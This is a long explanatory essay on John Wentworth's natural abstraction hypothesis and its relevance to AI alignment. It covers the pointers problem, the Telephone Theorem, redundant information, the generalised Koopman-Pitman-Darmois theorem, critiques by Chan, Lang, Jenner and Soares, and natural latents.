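# Natural abstractions research and how much time it needs to help AI alignment

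## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the structure of the physical world favours certain high-level concepts so strongly that very different minds, human or artificial, will come to use roughly the same ones, and that most everyday human concepts are among them. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, gave the hypothesis its standard form in 2021. Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. The hypothesis matters for alignment because an AI system cannot look after people or forests unless something inside it corresponds to "person" and "forest". Capable AI systems will form such concepts without anyone building them in if the hypothesis is right, but if it is wrong they may use concepts that people cannot recognise.

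### The pointers problem

People want trees to stay standing and their neighbours to be well, but they have no wishes about the particles that make up either. A goal for a machine has to connect the things people care about to whatever the machine keeps track of. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) explains why this is hard. When someone looks at a tree, only light reaches the eye, and the mind infers a tree to explain the light. The tree is then a latent variable, which is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Wentworth argues that human values are mostly a function of latent variables like this one, and hardly at all of raw sense data.

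Human values are also about the true state of those variables, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Suppose an AI shows its user pictures from several possible worlds and learns from how the user ranks them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is under way in an obscure country. The user mostly fails to notice, and ranks a world lower only when the pictures include a news photograph of mass graves. The AI concludes that its user dislikes news of genocide, rather than genocide itself. It could ask the user to rank its possible actions instead, but people cannot foresee the results of most actions and lack the concepts to understand some of them, as a premodern thinker would with genetic engineering. Observing people's behavior doesn't solve the problem either, because their choices don't show how much they care about strangers whom those choices never affect.

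Wentworth uses a simple model to trace these failures to one cause. He represents the human as an ideal reasoner with a utility function u(X) and a causal model of the world, whose variables X are mostly latent. The reasoner picks the action with the highest expected utility. The AI is supposed to help maximise u, but it has a different and presumably better model of the world. If it adopts the human's model, it also adopts the human's mistakes about how the world works, but if it keeps its own, the inputs to u may not exist in that model. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another mind's model, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and what "correspond" means.

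People sometimes care about things that correspond to nothing in the world, such as the happiness of ghosts. Trees, by contrast, are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you about the others, so even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice the pattern and benefit from it. The natural abstraction hypothesis is in effect the conjecture that most of what people care about is more like trees than like ghosts.

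### Abstraction and information

In this literature, an abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps the information useful for some purpose and drops the rest. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long outside review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a computer running a program. In full detail, the computer is an enormous number of moving electrons. An engineer can ignore nearly all of that detail, track the voltages at certain points on the chip, and predict the machine's behaviour almost as well. A programmer ignores the voltages too and thinks of a logical circuit. An ontology is the set of concepts in which a mind or a model describes the world, so the engineer and the programmer have different ontologies.

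Mutual information gives a way to measure what a summary keeps. It is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once you know Y. An honest report of a fair coin toss carries one bit about the toss. A second coin, tossed separately, carries none. Now let X be the full state of some system, f(X) a summary of it, and Y something that you want to predict. The summary loses nothing that matters for Y when

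I(f(X); Y) = I(X; Y)

which is the same as saying that your forecast of Y from the summary equals your forecast from the full state.

By itself this is too easy to satisfy, since even a silly summary is sufficient for predicting something. Wentworth therefore lets Y stand for everything "far away" from the system, meaning everything the system can influence only through many noisy steps. The jostling of molecules in a resistor makes no predictable difference to a distant part of the circuit, where only the relation between voltage and current, V = IR, matters. A gear consists of a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict how it affects the rest of the gearbox.

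### The hypothesis, and the case of a gas

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away from the system fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in ordinary thought and language. Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He considers convergence closer to mathematics, since theorems might one day establish it for a specified class of minds in specified environments.

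His evidence for abstractability is largely that science works. An early scientist who wondered what determines a sled's speed would have had billions of candidate variables, including the phase of the moon and any curses on the hill, but controlling a dozen or so is enough to get the same speed each time. John Maxwell, commenting on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, objected that the social sciences are a notable exception. This exception is awkward for the hypothesis because human values look more like a subject for the social sciences than for physics.

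The clearest example comes from the physics of gases, whose molecules can be modelled as billiard balls that collide without friction. Suppose balls of radius R stand in a line, a distance L apart, and someone strikes the first at an angle that is off by a tiny amount Δθ. It hits the second ball off-centre by about LΔθ, so the second ball leaves with an angular error of roughly (L/2R)Δθ. Each further collision multiplies the error by the same factor, so after n collisions it is about (L/2R)ⁿΔθ. Mathematicians call this exponential growth of small errors chaos. If the balls are twenty radii apart, the factor is ten, and an error of a billionth of a radian grows in about nine collisions until nobody can predict which way the next ball will go.

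By contrast, a one per cent uncertainty about the total energy stays at one per cent however long the balls keep moving, because collisions pass energy from ball to ball without changing the total. The number of balls and the volume of the box also stay constant. These three quantities, or equivalent ones such as temperature and pressure, appear in the ideal gas law, and nothing else helps predict the distant future of the gas. The best forecast of everything else is a probability distribution that is as uncertain as the known energy allows. This is the Boltzmann distribution.

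Greater intelligence hardly changes this. The post *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* argues that even a superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human one, would have instruments of finite precision, so it would track the same conserved quantities and make the same long-range predictions as a human physicist. In the line of balls above, measurements a thousand times finer would keep the balls predictable for three more collisions.

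The gas is a favourable case, though. Chaos explains why the useful summary is smaller than the system, but not how much smaller. A gas has roughly 10²³ molecules, and a summary that left out only ten million of the numbers describing them would be useless. People have observed that real summaries are tiny, but have not proved it. Maxwell also pointed out that a real box of gas may contain wind currents, and that tracking them gives slightly better predictions than the gas law alone. If extra detail always adds a little accuracy, there may be no sharp point at which every mind would stop adding it. It is also hard to see how an argument about colliding balls would extend to a concept like "humorous".

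### How the claims come apart

Chan, Lang and Jenner separate the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions, which they call the universality hypothesis, from Wentworth's mathematical account of what those abstractions are. In that account, natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, which is information that many different parts of a system each contain. For example, you can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but you can get the velocity of a single atom only from that atom. Minds might converge on similar abstractions even if the mathematics is wrong. Wentworth told the reviewers that he was less confident in his particular ways of formalising redundancy than in most of the other claims.

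Universality consists of several claims, and each can hold while the next fails. Even if the world abstracts well, so that good small summaries exist, different minds might discard different things. An AI might summarise a computer chip in a way that has nothing to do with logical circuits. Universality requires that nearly all minds draw on the same small pool of information. One mind may track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom.

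A common pool of abstractions need not contain distinct concepts. For example, a mind could track a mixture aω + bT of the gear's rotational speed ω and its temperature T, and each choice of the numbers a and b gives a slightly different abstraction. Such a mind would use the same information as a human engineer but have neither of the engineer's concepts. So the hypothesis also requires the pool to be roughly discrete, with ω and T as separate items and no mixtures of them that minds use.

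Even then, two minds might have different concepts. Someone who has never encountered snow has no concept of it, but learns one after very few examples. Chan, Lang and Jenner report Wentworth's claim that any general-purpose mind can similarly learn any natural abstraction once it has occasion to, unless the abstraction is too large for it. If this were false, an AI might think in natural abstractions that no human could learn.

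Finally, all of this might be true of some broad class of minds even if human concepts were mostly peculiar to humans. The concept "tree" depends chiefly on what trees are like, but "justice", as one commenter argued, may depend a good deal on social instincts that humans evolved by a long and accidental route. In 2021 Wentworth wrote that the summaries are "exactly" the concepts people typically use, while in his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* he refers to most human concepts. The weaker claim is easier to believe and still covers a great deal. Neither version implies that human values are natural abstractions, because the things people care about could all be natural while the way people weigh them against each other is not.

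The main argument for expecting different minds to form similar abstractions is that they need to predict similar things. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, and so would almost any other creature near the cat, for almost any purpose. Tracking each of the cat's hairs wouldn't help the mouse, because the effects of a hair are lost in noise before they reach it.

Wentworth also argues from how children learn words, in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview. For images of n bits, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules for sorting pictures into "apple" and "not apple", and picking out one by brute force takes about 2ⁿ labelled examples. Even a small picture has millions of bits. Babies need only one or two apples, so they must begin with a strong sense of which sorts of things a word might refer to. This shows that people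 share a short list of candidate concepts. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the list might come from the kind of brain that babies and their parents share.

Wentworth grants in the same interview that good performance alone does not force systems to use the same abstractions. A system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs and behave optimally, while everything in between looked like noise. He expects the additional pressure towards shared abstractions to come from how minds arise, because evolution and neural network training both favour solutions that keep working when the data or the internal settings change a little. According to Chan, Lang and Jenner, his working guess is that the hypothesis applies to "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", a phrase that has yet to be defined precisely. Because the hypothesis concerns the structures a system uses internally,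 an AI's ability to talk sensibly about trees is not enough to show that it has the human concept of a tree.

### One set of concepts or a limited menu

Maxwell's comments distinguish between a "useful" and a "unique" abstraction hypothesis, and later writers took up this distinction. The useful version is that there are compact summaries that are good for prediction. The unique version is that each phenomenon has only one natural summary, so people and AI systems will end up with the same one. The examples of sleds and gearboxes support only the useful version, but alignment becomes far easier only if the unique version is true.

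Maxwell thought the unique version pretty much false. Humans have almost identical brains, yet their languages, cultures and academic fields use different concepts. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and a superintelligent AI might come up with a concept just as natural that everybody else lacks. Another commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep their course by imagining a reference island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook the island for an emergency refuge, although it need not exist. Maxwell was still hopeful. If there are few enough useful abstractions, an AI could learn a range wide enough to include the human ones, and the remaining job would be to pick those out.

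Wentworth replied that the environment determines which concepts are available, and a mind's needs and values affect which of them it uses. An alien with no interest in the Earth's surface will have no concept of a tree, but no mind will have a concept that is almost but not quite "tree". He compared this to points on a page that form six clumps, in two rows of three. One algorithm will find six clusters, another will find two rows or three columns, and a poor one may find a single blob. They will differ slightly over where each cluster ends, but none of them will find a continuous range of answers between six clusters and one. If concepts work like this, a rough indication is enough to identify one, because there is no similar concept that the speaker could have meant instead.

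Much depends on this reply, which Wentworth offered in the discussion as an expectation, with the clumps as an analogy. The best objection in the thread starts from data compression. A lossless summary is the same for every purpose, but if even the smallest one is too big for a mind to handle, the mind has to leave out something relevant, and what it leaves out will depend on its goals. Concepts formed this way might well blend into one another. Wentworth answered a related point by saying that people can refer to a summary without holding it in their heads, as they do when they talk about the DNA that trees have in common. This helps explain how people can refer to a concept, but it does less to show that two minds that both have to simplify will do so in the same way. Charlie Steiner, another critic whom Chan, Lang and Jenner cite, has a similar worry that there may be too many closely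 similar natural abstractions for them to be useful in alignment.

### Who works on it

The hypothesis belongs to agent foundations, the study of what agents, goals and world models are and how to recognise them in a physical system. Wentworth arrived at it partly through biology. He told AXRP that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information about sugar in the water and using it to get what it needs, but their working models are systems of chemical dynamics that contain no goal or world model. The same problem arises with neural networks. Physics does not supply even the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and Wentworth takes that boundary to be an abstraction. Philosophers have long debated whether there are natural kinds, categories that match real divisions in the world. The hypothesis implies that there are, and it would count cars as well as trees,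 which is broader than many philosophers who believe in natural kinds would accept.

Wentworth publishes on the forum LessWrong, whose index of posts, *Natural Abstraction*, goes back to a toy model of his from December 2019 and includes "Alignment By Default" from August 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, paid for the project he announced in April 2021. He now works with David Lorell. According to the 2025 update of *The Plan*, their regular account of the research, they spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents, a kind of latent variable that one mind can reliably translate into another's terms. Other researchers approach abstraction differently. For example, Sam Eisenstat has a theory of concepts called condensation, and the research group Dovetail describes its aim in *Convergence of abstractions* as an algorithmic theory of abstractions. The entry *Natural abstractions*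 in the Shallow Review, a catalogue of AI safety research, estimates that the whole effort is equivalent to one to ten people working full time.

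## Which information survives over distance and time

In a gas, chaos erases nearly all information about where the molecules started, and only conserved quantities such as energy help predict the gas's distant future. Between about 2020 and 2022, Wentworth tried to show that something similar happens in any system whose parts affect one another only through their neighbours. The conserved quantities would then be good candidates for the system's natural abstractions, and researchers could search for them mathematically instead of guessing.

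### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of Telephone, players stand in a line and each whispers to the next what they heard. The words are usually lost by the end, but you may still be able to guess how long the message was, because players pass on its length fairly reliably. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem applies the same idea to physics. Suppose you try to measure a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. Each layer of air in between gets its information about the toaster from the layer before. Unpredictable disturbances, such as small air currents, destroy information along the way, but a predictable difference, such as the air being cooler than the toaster, doesn't matter because you can correct for it.

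The original message is M₀, and the later ones are M₁, M₂ and so on. They form a Markov chain, so each depends only on the one before it. Once you know M₅, learning M₄ would not improve your forecast of M₆. In a physical system, Mₙ is the state of a whole layer, or of the whole system at one moment, so no influence can bypass it. One commenter asked about starlight, which seems to reach the eye in a single step. Wentworth replied that the light crosses many layers of nearly empty space, and looks like it takes one step only because each layer transmits it almost perfectly.

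The proof starts from the fact that Mₙ₊₁ cannot contain more information about M₀ than Mₙ does, because all of it had to come through Mₙ:

I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ)

Mutual information cannot fall below zero either. If it starts out finite, it must therefore settle towards some limit, and the loss at each step must shrink towards nothing. That loss is the information about M₀ that Mₙ holds and Mₙ₊₁ lacks:

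I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) → 0

Now suppose the loss at some step is exactly zero. Then someone who sees only Mₙ and someone who sees only Mₙ₊₁ must make the same forecast of M₀. If fₙ(Mₙ) stands for the forecast P(M₀ | Mₙ), this means that

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

with probability 1. The forecast is a quantity that you can work out from either layer, and it carries all the information about M₀ that is left. Wentworth calls an equation of this kind a deterministic constraint.

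For example, suppose a system consists of two bits, each set at the start by a fair coin toss. The stable bit never changes, while the noisy bit flips with probability 0.1 at each step. Each step multiplies the noisy bit's correlation with its starting value by 0.8. The noisy bit carries 0.53 bits of information about that value after one step, 0.08 after five and 0.008 after ten. After 20 steps the correlation is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, which leaves about 0.0001 bits. The stable bit still carries 1 bit, so by then anyone trying to work out how the system started can ignore the noisy one.

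The constraints need to hold only in the limit, so they also allow some less obvious cases. Suppose you cut two pieces of string to match an original, each with a small random error of typical size σ, and throw the original away. You then copy each piece twice in the same way, and keep repeating this. Errors accumulate with every copy, but the number of strings doubles each round, so the errors largely cancel in the average. Successive rounds add σ²/2, σ²/4, σ²/8 and so on to the variance of the average, and the total never exceeds σ². However long you continue, the strings together are at least as informative as a single measurement of the original with error σ.

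Wentworth's proof dealt with the simple case in which the information stops falling altogether. Chan, Lang and Jenner proved a version for when the information levels off gradually, in which the forecasts converge in probability to a limit. In the appendix to *Natural Abstractions* (2023), they warn against taking "deterministic" literally, since successive forecasts may never be exactly equal.

They also point out that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the surviving summary. If each layer perfectly copies the one before, the theorem holds even though no information is lost. Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as a reason to expect distant parts of a system to interact through a low-dimensional summary, and they call this false in the appendix. This matters because the abstractability claim is about small summaries. Another reader found the mathematics "pretty tautological" because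 you can always replace a message by the best forecast based on it, and your uncertainty can't keep growing for ever. That seems to me too dismissive of the string example, but the theorem does assume very little and can therefore show very little.

Wentworth also hoped the theorem would make abstractions easier to compute. In a follow-up to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he notes that working out how some variables in a network relate to others is, in general, #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as a class of counting problems with no known fast method. Finding conserved quantities requires solving equations, which is still difficult but avoids summing over every possible state of the system.

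### Redundant information

The Telephone Theorem gives a separate summary for each way of dividing a system into layers. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, from early 2022, Wentworth looked for a single summary that would work for all of them. He started by observing that you can learn what pencils are like from many different pencils, then use that to predict many others. The redundant information hypothesis is that all natural abstractions are functions of this kind of redundant information.

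Wentworth defines "redundant" precisely using a procedure called resampling. It starts with variables X₁, …, Xₙ and one set of values for them. Each step picks a variable at random, discards its value, and draws a new one from its probability distribution given the current values of all the others. After many steps, the redundant information is whatever the final values still reveal about the original ones. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. Wentworth is interested in whatever influence of the starting values remains, whereas statisticians want that influence to disappear quickly.

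Suppose the variables are the genomes of a large number of people. If you discard one genome and draw a new one based on the rest, the new one will match the old wherever everyone has the same sequence. If a tenth of people carry some mutation, the new genome will have about a 10% chance of carrying it. This process soon erases one person's peculiarities but preserves what human genomes have in common.

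A coin and a written record of how it landed make an even simpler system. If the record is always right, you can restore either one from the other, so one bit survives indefinitely. If the record is wrong a tenth of the time, each redraw copies the previous value with a 10 per cent chance of error, as with the noisy bit. After 20 redraws, alternating between the coin and the record, almost no information about the original value is left.

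Resampling is related to the Telephone Theorem because information that travels through many layers must be computable from each of them. When you redraw a variable in one layer of a gear, the other layers still determine the gear's rotation speed, so the speed survives, as does anything else that travels far, whichever layers you choose. Once you know all the redundant information, distant parts of the system should be independent, so the rattling of atoms on one side of the gear won't help you predict the rattling on the other. Wentworth also argues that the remaining detail stays local, meaning each piece of metal still interacts directly only with its neighbours. You could then study one part of the gear closely without modelling the rest.

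Wentworth only sketched these proofs, and Chan, Lang and Jenner were not sure that the link to the Telephone Theorem could be proved. One difficulty is that a finite system eventually loses all trace of its starting values if every combination of values is possible. Wentworth's example is a stick measured n times, with a typical error of σ. Suppose you redraw the stick's length from the measurements, then the measurements from the length, and so on. After T rounds, the average measurement will drift by about σ√(2T/n). With errors of a centimetre and 10,000 measurements, the drift is about a millimetre after 50 rounds and a centimetre after 5,000. So the length survives if there are many more measurements than rounds, and disappears if there are far fewer. Wentworth let the number of variables go to infinity and left mathematicians to decide which limit to take first.

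The definition can also count too much as redundant. If a system contains every variable exactly twice, you can restore each one from its copy, so all the information counts as redundant. Redrawing several variables at once would exclude these trivial cases, but nobody has a principled way to choose how many to redraw.

Whether information is redundant also depends on which variables are used to describe the system. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line. If you describe the particles by their positions, either position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. The separation doesn't reveal which side they are on, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physics acts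 locally, which strongly favours descriptions that divide the world into neighbouring patches. The reviewers were sceptical, since describing a large group of particles by its centre of mass seems reasonable.

A commenter on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* raised the related worry that different observers might arrive at different abstractions. A real gear probably contains no randomness, so the probabilities used for redrawing must belong to some observer. The pencil example also begins with variables that are already pencils, even though the theory is supposed to explain the concept of a pencil. I think this is the most serious objection to the approach as a theory of *natural* abstractions, because the choice of variables could build in the concepts that the method then finds.

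### Small summaries of many variables

Even if you know the right abstraction, it may be hard to write down what it implies. If a chair consists of a hundred small patches of wood that can each be in ten states, a full table of their joint probabilities needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Wentworth hoped to find a much shorter description by extending the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem from statistics.

The theorem is about sufficient statistics, which are summaries of data that keep everything relevant to some unknown parameters. To estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution, for example, you need only the mean and variance of your sample, whether you have ten measurements or a million. Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, was one of three authors who independently worked out when a summary of fixed size is possible. For independent draws from a single distribution,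 and under some technical conditions, it is possible exactly when the distribution has the form

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( f(Θ) · Σ g(Xᵢ) ) · Π h(Xᵢ)

Here Θ stands for the parameters, and g turns each data point into a short list of numbers. The function f does the same for the parameters, h does not depend on the parameters, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The sum Σ g(Xᵢ) is the summary. For a normal distribution, g(x) is the pair (x, x²). Distributions of this form make up the exponential family, which includes the Boltzmann distribution from the physics of gases.

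In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth drops the requirement that the data points be independent and identically distributed. He assumes instead that they form a sparse network, in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a summary of D numbers captures everything the data reveal about Θ, the distribution must have the exponential form, except for a limited number of variables. If every variable can be shielded from the rest of the network by a set of at most k others, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. In a circuit built from simple logic gates, k is 6, so a summary of three numbers allows fewer than 108 exceptions even if the circuit has a million gates.

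The main step of the proof, in *The Additive Summary Equation*, starts with the logarithm of the probability of the data under Θ and subtracts its value under fixed reference parameters. Because the network is sparse, the result is a sum of terms that each involve only a few variables. Each variable has a response, which is how the sum changes, across all values of Θ, when that variable changes slightly. If D numbers capture everything, these responses can point in at most D independent directions. The proof then picks at most D variables whose responses cover all those directions, and holds them and their neighbours fixed. However the rest of the system varies, its responses stay within the same D directions, so a sum of D numbers summarises its whole effect. The exceptions come from the fixed variables and the terms that involve them.

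The argument requires smooth functions. Otherwise, one could pack any number of real numbers into a single one, and saying that a summary has D dimensions would mean nothing. A commenter on *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* noticed another missing condition. The range of possible data must not depend on the parameter. If numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown maximum θ, the largest number in the sample is all you need to estimate θ, but the distribution is outside the exponential family. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore had to make the statement more precise to prove it. They specified the spaces and functions involved, and used a general form that also covers networks without directed arrows. Even so, they called their published statement almost formal, because some technical conditions still needed work.

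Wentworth planned to use the theorem to show that abstractions lead to exponential-family distributions, by substituting a system's redundant information for Θ. This requires the summary to be small and the system to remain sparse after conditioning on the redundant information. Wentworth thought he had a proof, but later told the reviewers that it was wrong and put the chance that the whole statement was false at 80 per cent. The statistical theorem still holds, but its relevance to natural abstractions is unclear.

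### Finite systems and encoding

The theorems concern the limit of infinite distance, but people use abstractions at ordinary distances. The rotation speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but not to anybody in another galaxy, because noise erases it over that distance. Taken literally, the Telephone Theorem would count the speed as lost information. Similarly, if the noisy bit in the two-bit example flipped with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, it would still carry about 0.86 bits after 20 steps, although almost nothing would remain after a few thousand. An engineer concerned with the next 20 steps would want to track that bit. Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that finite distances raise questions the theorems do not address, such as whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or blend into one another.

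Their appendix sketches one result of Wentworth's that does apply to finite systems. Suppose many variables carry information about some target Y, and we remove them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information. The losses cannot add up to more than the total information about Y. If that total is 10 bits and there are 10,000 variables, then at some point removing any one of the remaining variables would lose at most 0.001 bits. The information about Y has then reached a plateau, and whatever is left of it is nearly redundant. Wentworth hypothesizes that interesting abstractions appear at such plateaus. The argument doesn't guarantee this, because the plateau might come only after all the information about Y is gone.

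Mutual information also ignores how hard it is to extract the information. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If such a function f gives every input a different output, f(X) contains all the information in X, but knowing f(X) is no practical help in finding X. Two minds' versions of an abstraction could therefore share all their information even if neither mind had a feasible way to translate the other's version. Chan, Lang and Jenner conclude that a full theory has to cover how minds represent abstractions. Alignment researchers would need that part of the theory in particular, because they want to find and recognise concepts inside an AI.

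Wentworth agreed with the reviewers about finite systems and encoding, and said he was working on both. He also withdrew a stronger claim. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, he had called abstractability "basically proven", assuming his proofs held up, while admitting that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. The reviewers objected that the summary's low dimension was the whole point of the claim. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited and had relied on intuitions from physics.

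### Soares's review

Nate Soares, who had earlier pursued much the same idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a harsher review in 2023. He shared Wentworth's hope that concepts such as "window" might be as hard to do without as energy is when describing a gas. He had worked to understand the mathematics, and questioned Wentworth about it throughout a journey of about 36 hours. He found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely.

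Soares concentrated on the resampling theorem. When he offered a counterexample in which the same variables kept recurring, Wentworth explained that the variables all had to be different, so the theorem needs infinitely many of them. Soares then constructed a case in which the mutual information in the infinite system was not the limit of its values in larger and larger finite ones. The world contains only finitely many windows, so he could not see what the theorem implied about them. Wentworth had said he was aiming for a physicist's rigour rather than a mathematician's. Soares replied that physicists use equations that work in finite cases and may break down at infinity, whereas this theorem worked only at infinity. He considered this a fatal flaw because he already knew how to identify abstractions in ideal cases like the gas, and wanted a theory for the less tidy ones.

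Soares had a different complaint about the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. In the gear example, Θ is the rotation speed, and the summary G is a recipe for estimating that speed from a patch of metal. The theorem assumes that a small G exists, but Soares wanted to know why the world contains so many good summaries and how to find them. Wentworth had thought it was enough for Θ to be small. He agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and admitted that he kept confusing the two.

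More generally, Soares objected that Wentworth presented suggestive mathematics as if it established his claims about human concepts. One of his examples came from other work, in which Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because markets sometimes turn down certain gains. If a stranger offers a deal that costs Alice $1 and gives Bob $3, and then the same deal with the roles reversed, Alice vetoes the first and Bob the second, so each misses out on $2. Soares pointed out that two capable people would accept both deals, and Wentworth appeared to change his mind. Soares also considered a kinder interpretation, that Wentworth had only meant his theorems felt related to his beliefs, but Wentworth rejected it when he commented on a draft.

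Soares's complaints about finite systems and missing summaries are hard to dispute, and Wentworth largely accepted them in his replies to Soares and the other reviewers. But he defended his informal style, saying he had kept the proofs as sketches because he didn't yet know the right way to handle finite approximations and saw little value in making the wrong version rigorous. He later acknowledged that the finite case had been harder than he expected.

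Soares was still enthusiastic about the research direction on balance, and thought that someone could plausibly repair the resampling theorem. But he expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would admit very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which of them it used. Better proofs alone would not settle that disagreement. By May 2023, when he published *The Lightcone Theorem*, Wentworth had relied on the Telephone Theorem as his main foundation for about a year and a half and was already looking for a better one. His later work on natural latents builds approximation into the definitions.

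## Natural latents and the translation of concepts between minds

Wentworth's work with David Lorell on natural latents answers Soares's complaint that the resampling theorem covered only infinite systems. They define a natural latent as a latent variable that meets two conditions, measure in bits how far a real variable falls short of each, and carry those errors through the proofs. The Telephone Theorem concerned information that survives over long distances in a system, but *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from the question of when one mind can be sure that another mind's concepts contain its own.

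### Two models of the same observations

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the world. Both models cover two observations, X₁ and X₂, which might be the states of two separate pieces of a gas, and both give them the same probabilities:

P(X₁, X₂ | Mᴬ) = P(X₁, X₂ | Mᴮ)

Alice explains the observations with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob explains them with Λᴮ. Nothing assumed so far connects the two variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous by arguing that theories can agree on every testable prediction and still have quite different contents. Alice wants a guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent Bob uses. Anyone who knew the state of Bob's concepts could then work out the state of hers.

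She cannot have this guarantee if Bob may use any latent he likes, because he could choose one that has nothing to do with the observations. Wentworth and Lorell therefore require each latent to account for everything that the two observations have in common. This is mediation, and it means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know Λ:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0

The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, since one roll helps you predict the next only by providing evidence about the bias. If Bob has many latent variables, Λᴮ stands for all of them together.

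The other condition is redundancy. A latent is redundant, or a "redund" in the paper's vocabulary, if you can work it out from either observation alone:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any patch shows it. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container comes very close to being one. Each part of the gas gives the same temperature reading, and once you know it, the positions of the molecules in one part don't help you predict those in another. When the conditions hold only roughly, the left-hand sides of these equations are the errors. The mediation error is the information that the observations still share once you know Λ, and each redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once you know one of the observations.

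### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem is that if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is any redundant variable over the same observations, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, Λ carries all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and this includes Λ′ because either observation alone reveals it.

The proof takes a few lines. Start with the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when you know Λ, and separate the part that X₁ would remove from the part that it would leave:

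H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)

Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so the last term is at most H(Λ′ | X₁). To limit the other term, put X₂ alongside Λ′. The pair must tell you at least as much about X₁ as Λ′ does on its own:

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′, X₂; X₁ | Λ) = I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂)

The term on the far right is at most H(Λ′ | X₂), because nothing can tell you more about Λ′ than you have left to learn. Putting the pieces together gives

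H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

In the exact case, all three terms on the right are zero, so Λ leaves no uncertainty about Λ′. In the approximate case, the terms are the mediation error and the two redundancy errors, and the bound is their sum. Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound by manipulating diagrams of Bayesian networks, which show how a distribution splits into factors.

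They illustrate the bound with a woman called Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips of the coin. If all biases from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand, the two medians nearly always agree, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. With an error of 0.058 bits for each batch, knowing the bias would leave at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of those errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. Someone who knew the bias would therefore guess the median wrongly at most 3 per cent of the time.

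### What Alice can guarantee

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so every mediator determines it. That includes Bob's latent, which we assume is a mediator. Alice is therefore guaranteed that Bob's latent determines hers, without knowing anything else about how he thinks.

Only natural latents give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Once you know X₁, you have nothing left to learn about it. He could also use X₂. The guarantee must hold in both cases, so Alice must be able to work out her latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The argument still works when the conditions hold only approximately.

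By the same theorem, a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every mediator contains it, and the largest redundant variable, since it contains every redundant variable. If Bob's latent is natural too, the two latents determine each other, so they are the same concept under different labels. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this is why many minds might converge on natural latents. A mind with little room to store or transmit information has a reason to use the smallest mediator, and a mind that cannot rely on any single input has a reason to track information that many inputs share. They offer this as intuition and have no theorem about what a trained system will learn.

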